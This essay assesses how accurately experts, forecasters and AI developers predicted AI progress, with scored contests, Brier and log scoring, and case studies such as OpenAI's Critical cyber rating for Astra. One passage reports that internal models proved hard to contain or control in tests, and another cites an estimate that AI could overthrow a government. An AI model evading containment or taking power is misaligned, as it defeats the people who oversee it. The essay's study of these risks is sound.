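OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking is "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. The announcement was therefore a report of new results and involved almost no prediction.

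In further tests, Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploitation, but OpenAI suspected that the training data had included some of the answers. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results led OpenAI to rate the model Critical on 1 September, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. Its willingness to accept these delays, like Microsoft's investment, is evidence that the company meant what it said.

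OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

Outside tests also showed a large gain. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, used challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

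On 1 December the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Zero Energy had stronger security than the network in the April test and, unlike that network, no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI wrote that the results highlight a rapid advance in hacking ability since April.

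The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the public version, that nobody was defending the network, and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Zero Energy is also a single simulated network, so results on it are better evidence for the part of OpenAI's definition about attacking hardened targets than for the part about many real systems.

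### Whether anyone forecast the jump in hacking ability

No one is known to have predicted before OpenAI trained Astra that a model would reach the Critical level in 2026, but several earlier statements came close.

OpenAI first published its framework of capability thresholds in December 2023, long before its models approached them. Its staff evidently thought such capabilities were possible and worth preparing for, but setting a threshold is not a prediction of when a model will cross it.

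The December 2025 warning is a better candidate. In it, OpenAI said hacking ability would keep rising quickly, which it did in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But the warning was about High, the level below Critical, and OpenAI did not estimate how soon a model might exceed High.

In April 2026, AISI also predicted that future models would be more capable still, and that test networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It then built harder networks with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Yet *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". AISI's surprise is the best evidence that Astra was a jump in capability, because its staff had tested leading models for three years and had already seen progress outpace their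 own trend estimates, yet still expected slower progress.

According to The Decoder, AISI thinks that models increasingly gain hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Mythos Preview. Anyone who expected models to become much better programmers could therefore have expected them to become better hackers, but would still have needed a way to estimate how much better.

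OpenAI may have been able to forecast Astra's hacking ability from much smaller models, as it had done for GPT-4's coding results. If it made such a forecast internally, publishing it with its original date would provide much stronger evidence of foresight than the August statement does.

### The gap between private and public models

Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before the public learned its test results, and OpenAI released Astra less than a month after announcing that the model might be Critical. These delays were short because both companies soon decided to give outsiders access. A developer that keeps a model for its own use can leave the public uninformed for much longer.

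On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

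The report describes what employees believe, and the companies have not published test results that would let outsiders judge the size of the gap. Some insiders also thought developers could fix the problem. But if the account is right, the difference between private and public knowledge is much larger than it was in 2019. At that time, outsiders knew how OpenAI had built GPT-2, and two students with free computing time made a similar model within six months. Few outsiders could build a model like Astra, so they depend on the developer to let them test it.

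As the gap grows, outsiders find it harder to tell a forecast from inside information. OpenAI said in November that 2027 could bring an avalanche of advances in the main stage of training, but its staff may already have seen some of them.

Developers could remove much of this doubt by stating which models they had already tested when they made a prediction. OpenAI named the model in its August 2026 warning and said the tests had taken place over the previous few days. This made the warning more useful to governments and security teams, who needed to know how soon to act, but it also showed that OpenAI was describing a model it already had.

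## Scored forecasts by experts, forecasters and outsiders

Developers choose which of their predictions to publish, and the public often learns of a prediction together with the result. Forecasting contests and surveys avoid both problems, and several have covered AI since 2021. Most participants, including experts, expected slower progress on AI benchmarks than occurred.

### How to score a probability

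Someone who gave an event a 70% chance was neither simply right nor simply wrong when it happens. A scoring rule turns the probability and the outcome into a number. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains that forecasting tournaments use the Brier score. In its simplest form, for a yes-or-no question, this is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

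The rule gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 90%, she can expect a worse score of 0.25, because the added penalty if the event doesn't happen outweighs the gain if it does.

The logarithmic score is −log₂ p, where p is the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 50% gets a penalty of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. A language model's loss is the same measure averaged over many words, though usually with natural logarithms.

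Brier and logarithmic scoring differ most on events that nearly everyone thought unlikely, which include capability jumps. If such an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get almost the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.9998), although the first forecaster thought the event 100 times as likely. The second forecaster's logarithmic score is twice the first's (13.3 bits and 6.6 bits). Under either method, one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

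### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley whose group had released the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would have reached on four benchmarks by each June from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind. The first results arrived in June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
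|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Yet Steinhardt had been surprised by how fast they expected MATH scores to rise, from a best of 6.9% when the contest began to 52% by 2025.

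The size of the miss on MATH depended partly on luck, because Google announced Minerva's result on the day the question closed. If Google had waited a day, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Their forecast of 21% for the following year would still have been wrong.

Low pay might also explain some of the error, since the prizes came to about $20 per participant for each question. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. The group put the chance that the score would be above 50.3% even by then at only about one in four.

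In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June, along with his reasons. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that the MATH score had risen to 69.6%. He had given a 41% chance to a lower score, so the result was close to the middle of his range. For MMLU, he had given a 66% chance to a score below the actual result. Most of the sources of improvement he had listed for MATH contributed, but he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data. He was therefore right on two questions, for mostly the right reasons. However, he had already seen Minerva, so he was forecasting how progress would continue after a jump and had not foreseen the jump itself.

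A contest entrant commented that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Another commenter replied that a prediction market should welcome such knowledge. A contest can establish when someone made a forecast, but a less scrupulous entrant could have used the same information and appeared to have excellent judgement.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

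For the largest comparison of experts with skilled generalists, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. From June to October 2022, participants answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another to revise their answers.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups, 0.18 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. Both the superforecasters and these experts did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

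On AI, both groups were too pessimistic about progress, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
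| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four questions were far from independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all four results. Multiplying the probabilities as if the questions were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The experts' lead is real, but it may come from having been less wrong about a single development.

The experts may also have been readier to expect rapid progress in any technology. On climate technology, expecting faster progress made them less accurate than superforecasters. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than superforecasters did. These results can't establish a general bias, because different experts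 may have driven the results in each field, but they are a reason to doubt that the experts' lead on AI came entirely from knowing more about AI.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. A rule that predicts no change will always miss a capability jump, so its good overall record is no reason to use it for AI. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over a typical individual.

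Steinhardt ranked the tournament's MATH and MMLU forecasts against others. He put Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, about level with himself, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The ranking was provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, and he used Metaculus's 2023 predictions in place of results that were not yet known. The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were especially poor. They gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%, a level that GPT-4 passed in 2023.

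The next batch of questions will resolve in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. Accuracy on the first batch doesn't help much in choosing between such views, because the Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

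### The olympiad forecasts

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had also put probabilities on an olympiad gold medal. They disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, and in November 2021 they looked for a question they would answer differently. Christiano (2022) recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the olympiads of 2022 to 2025 would win gold under the contest's time limits, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

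OpenAI's experimental model and a Google model both reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. The forecast scores below treat each group's probability in the 2022 tournament as if one person had given it.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 5.44 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 3.64 |
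| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 3.54 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 2.64 |
| Someone who answers 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 1.00 |

Yudkowsky scored 1 bit better than Christiano because he had given twice the probability to an AI winning gold. Christiano had written that a win would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit". Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have scored only about an eighth of a bit better, because the 92% chance he gave that outcome is not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. A 1-bit lead is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky's judgement. He did better than the others in the table, apart from the imaginary forecaster, but he also thought gold unlikely.

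Some people at the time thought a gold medal was much more likely. In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader gave 30%, and another believed that most deep-learning researchers would give more than 16%. A trader on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, reported pushing the probability down from 58% to 40%. Early prices on such a market are poor evidence of informed opinion, and nobody surveyed deep-learning researchers. Still, the gold medal may have surprised professional forecasters more than it surprised people who worked on neural networks.

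The result also depended on the choice of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems both models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Five was just enough for gold, so with a slightly harder fifth problem, both companies could have missed the medal and the ranking in the table could have been reversed. Christiano had expected gold to be a noisy measure and had separately given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which neither model solved.

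### The survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, surveyed 421 people about what would happen in 2025. Most had worked in AI, but for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so these respondents were unusually likely to expect fast progress.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

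| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
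| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022, but the near-perfect one on FrontierMath was partly a coincidence. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the combined median fell between the two.

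Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected it later.

The respondents were overconfident about revenue. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, 70–87% of these ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold from its true level at the end of 2024.

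The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "High", which it did. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that they underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But OpenAI rates its own models and first applied the "High" rating as a precaution, so the respondents may have misjudged how cautious the company would be as much as how capable its models would become.

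### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey aims to map the full range of views on AI's abilities, adoption and effects, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Most of the survey's questions are still open, but several forecasts have already proved too low.

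Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel predicted the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems in total. The forecast was clearly too low, but the small test set made the miss look larger than the underlying gain in programming ability.

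The panel also predicted the length of software tasks that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The model had finished training before the survey began, so the panel lacked mainly information about an existing system.

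In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed these and other forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

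Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he expected a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster one continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. A low score may keep doubling, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences took part in a survey that asked when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and OpenAI had announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who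 predicted the advance.

Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. People who raise all their AI forecasts because benchmark scores have risen quickly could overestimate effects that depend on how businesses use the technology.

### Developers' staff compared with academics

No published contest compares the accuracy of AI developers' staff with that of academics. The 2022 tournament compared experts with superforecasters. The LEAP panel records its members' professions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. But it compared these groups' forecasts with one another rather than with outcomes, and the industry group is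 much broader than the staff of the few companies that build the leading models.

Public statements by the heads of those companies are the closest substitute. Todd thinks the company heads were slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. If so, they came closer than superforecasters did. By September, however, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions about AI, and only one, the olympiad gold medal, had come true. The failed predictions included Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

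The conclusions differ partly because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a small error in Todd's grading but a complete miss in the Ledger's. Neither comparison is fair, since company leaders choose what to predict in public and the Ledger covers the most prominent predictions. A proper test would ask researchers inside and outside the companies the same questions on the same day, and record which unreleased models the insiders had seen.

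### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had defended the importance of GPT-3 in 2020, published the essay "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, before he worked at OpenAI and more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes AI's progress year by year in the most plausible detailed future he could imagine. He did not attach probabilities to its events, so the essay can't fairly be given a Brier score.

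The essay correctly predicted that companies would refine very large models into chatbots and that training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Its dates were less reliable. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero played at a strong human level by November 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to reshape politics and divide the internet. As with OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2, the technology for this arrived, but its use for manipulation has not yet become widespread. The essay was published well in advance and was far more specific than Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". But it gave no probabilities, so readers can't tell which events Kokotajlo was sure of and which he added to complete the story.

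In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several co-authors published their next scenario, *AI 2027*, which included many more numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They raised the estimate to about 75% after more data arrived in July 2026.

The scenario's errors went in both directions. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI by the end of 2025, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion, and $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. They also disclosed that an error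 in one of their original graphs made the forecast look faster than their model implied.

Eli Lifland's forecasts have missed in both directions, which is a reason not to sort forecasters into those who understand AI and those who don't. His forecast for MATH in Steinhardt's contest was so far below the actual result that he called it "quite poor". Four years later he helped write a scenario in which AI progressed faster than it actually did on most measures.

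### Changes of mind in 2026

Many forecasters expected faster progress by the end of 2026 than they had at the start of the year. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) scored predictions made in January and found that one, about the length of software task AI could complete, looked too conservative by early March. The expert panel's forecasts changed more slowly. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, on a scale up to 10 where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The average rating rose by 0.2 points for experts and 0.4 for superforecasters.

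Forecasters have also revised their views of how well AI can do their job. In a survey published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI was probably level with skilled human forecasters on the benchmark. De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he had changed his mind within a year about whether AI could come close to skilled human forecasters.

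Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had seen AI improve rapidly in subjects where a computer can check the answers, and he concluded that it could do the same in AI research.

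Christiano's forecast moved further. In 2022 he had given a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and said that an olympiad gold medal might raise it to 40%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he gave a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slowed its development. The two forecasts describe different things, but the change is clearly much larger than the increase he had said a gold medal might cause.

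These revisions show that the forecasters respond to evidence, which is a different skill from anticipating it. Patel and Christiano changed their minds after AI had solved important problems in mathematics, when many other people were doing the same. Their new forecasts will be stronger evidence once they can be compared with outcomes.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, still expects a longer wait than Kokotajlo does. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He had earlier argued that the wait would be several decades, so he may have shortened his estimate too.

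Neither outcome would prove a 20% or a 50% forecast wrong, but Kokotajlo and Erdil also made predictions for 2027 that will be easier to compare. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

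## Whether access, judgement or luck explains the hits

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress, so the few who expected more stand out. They may have seen private results, reasoned better from public ones, or been lucky among the many who guessed boldly. All three explanations can be partly true, but each would produce a different track record.

| Explanation | Who should be right | How often | About what |
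|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers' staff and people they confide in | Very often, but only a few months ahead | Abilities they have already measured |
| Judgement | The same people repeatedly, wherever they work | More often than peers with the same information | Many subjects, including ones on which nobody has private data |
| Luck | Different people each time | As often as the odds of their claims imply | Anything, with no link between their reasons and the outcome |

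### How much access explains

Access explains the 2026 warnings about Claude Mythos Preview and Astra, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already tested those models. It can't explain Noam Brown's posts about longer thinking, which predate OpenAI's breakthrough, or Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, which he wrote as an outsider. Access also wasn't enough on its own, since a Microsoft research chief visited OpenAI and saw no breakthrough coming.

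Amodei's work at Baidu gave him an early look at the scaling trend, but his colleagues saw it too, and Baidu published much of it. Patel asked him in 2023 why he had extrapolated from speech to everything else when so few others had. "I genuinely don't know," he answered. He suggested that most researchers were concentrating on the problem in front of them. Looking beyond that problem takes judgement, but Amodei also said that his obsession with scaling "may just have been random", in which case he was lucky that the subject paid off.

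### The luck calculation

Suppose 2,000 researchers each make one bold claim that has a 2% chance of being true. On average, 40 of them will be right by chance. All 40 could sincerely explain how they saw it coming, so one correct prediction is very weak evidence of skill.

Three correct predictions are much harder to attribute to luck than one. If 2,000 researchers each make three independent claims, and each claim has a 2% chance of being right by luck, the chance that a given researcher gets all three right is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. Luck would therefore produce an average of 2,000 × 0.000008 = 0.016 such researchers, or about one in every 60 groups of this size.

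That calculation assumes that nobody made more than three claims. If each researcher makes 20 claims over a career, the chance that at least three come true by luck is about 0.7%, so about 14 people will have three or more hits by luck alone.

Even if some researchers have real insight, they may not be identifiable from their records. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 are right 10% of the time, five times as often as everyone else. Each has a 32% chance of at least three hits in 20 claims, so six or seven of them would reach that number. About twice as many of the other researchers would reach it by luck.

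Correct predictions based on scaling are not independent either. Someone who believed in 2018 that models would keep improving as they got larger would have expected GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each to beat its predecessor. All three predictions rested on the same belief, so they were likely to succeed or fail together.

Suppose that each of the 2,000 researchers has a different theory with a 2% chance of being right, and that each prediction from a correct theory comes true 90% of the time. We would then expect about 29 researchers (2,000 × 0.02 × 0.9³) to get three hits from a correct theory, roughly 1,800 times as many as with independent claims. Three hits from one theory are therefore only slightly better evidence of skill than a single hit.

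A spectacular hit can even be a sign of poor judgement. The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang reached this conclusion in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* from a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) describes their analysis of years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal. The forecasters closest to conventional opinion were the most accurate overall, while those who became famous for one or two contrarian successes were wrong more often than not. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals make more extreme forecasts, so they are more likely to predict an extreme event.

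This finding applies less well to AI, where people who consistently expected faster progress in mathematics did better than the consensus. But some of them, like the experts in the 2022 tournament, may simply have expected rapid change in every field.

Knowing that success stories are selective does little to stop them from influencing people. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* reports an experiment in which selected examples strongly influenced people's bets even when they acknowledged that the examples were biased.

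### Amodei's misses

Amodei has been unusually open about his errors. He told Patel that when he first looked at GPT-3 and Anthropic's early models, they seemed to have grasped the essence of language, and he was not sure how much further they needed scaling. He expected more scaling to work but wondered whether reinforcement learning would use compute more efficiently. He said he was "not prescient" about this, because scaling up text prediction kept bringing large gains. Reinforcement learning did become a major source of progress with o1 in 2024, so he had identified an important method several years early.

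He had also once expected AI to pass quickly through the whole range of human ability. By 2023 he had found that models could be nearly superhuman at writing a page without the letter E but still make foolish mistakes in simple proofs.

Amodei said he had been wrong about most things, but that "being right about 10% of the stuff" puts a person well ahead of many others. The figure is a casual estimate, but if it is even roughly right, his success with scaling is little reason to trust his next bold forecast on another subject.

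Two other forecasts from the same interview have since come due. Amodei thought that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In 2026 Patel told him he had been right, but said that he, Patel, had expected a system that good to automate large parts of office work. Amodei also warned that models might enable large-scale biological attacks within two or three years, and said the chance could be 50-50. It is unclear whether this warning was correct. Developers have since added safeguards, but the trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from the chatbots of mid-2025.

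### OpenAI's low expectations for ChatGPT

OpenAI's staff badly underestimated demand for ChatGPT, which reached a million users within five days of its release on 30 November 2022. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), most of them guessed that it would attract 10,000 to 50,000 users, and colleagues called a suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. Willison (2023) quotes another account, in which some employees bet on the number of users in the first week and the highest guess was 100,000. The accounts don't quite match, but in both, typical guesses were far below the actual number.

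The later figures are less certain. Two people familiar with the numbers told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison considers this more reliable than the often-repeated figure of 100 million, which came from a company that estimates web traffic.

Access to a better model contributed to the mistake. Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022. Employees had grown used to it and no longer thought much of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the company's podcast that people who build a model adapt to it so quickly that they struggle to see it as outsiders will (OpenAI 2025). He recalled that Sutskever asked ChatGPT ten hard questions the night before the launch and found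 only about five answers acceptable.

Altman told Stratechery that he had expected ChatGPT to do well, though not as well as it did. His launch-day post, which Willison (2025) reproduces, said that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal, i think", which supports his claim that he expected it to do well. But podcast host Andrew Mayne remembered Altman telling the staff Christmas party a few weeks after the launch that interest would die down.

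Most of this evidence consists of recollections, but staff recall not expecting a success, which is the opposite of what hindsight bias should produce. They failed to predict what people would do with a model rather than what it could do. The ability was not new, since GPT-3.5 had been available for months.

### The forecast about AI-written code

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. Fore (2025) reported the forecast that week in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, so its date is reliable. A photo caption in the article presented the twelve-month forecast as a firm prediction, without the "may".

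After six months the forecast was far from true across the industry, as ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* pointed out. A month later, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested a more generous reading that covered only Anthropic. It estimated that AI was writing about half the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects. The share was about 90% on a minority of teams, and would be closer to 90% overall if it included scripts that staff ran only once.

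Amodei told an interviewer that the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When pressed, he said that it applied to many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research objected more to this defence than to the forecast, and noted that he has an incentive to make AI progress look fast.

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was right about the direction but too early. Redwood Research expected it to take 9 to 15 months to come true at Anthropic. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast after a year. The blog's author had saved it expecting to laugh at it, but now thought that AI might well be writing at least 90% of all new lines of code.

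The share of lines written by AI was also a weak measure, because AI can easily produce large amounts of low-value code, so its share can rise much faster than programmers' productivity. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that 90% of lines was a very weak criterion and did not mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He also doubted that, three years earlier, he would have predicted so much progress in programming in particular.

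Amodei's errors do not all come from optimism. In the same interview he guessed that Anthropic's revenue growth, about tenfold a year until then, would slow somewhat in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter. At that rate they grow about 3-fold in three months, compared with about 1.8-fold at the planned rate. Amodei blamed the surge for Anthropic's shortage of computing power.

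### The research intern and self-fulfilling forecasts

In October 2025 Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a legitimate AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human work.

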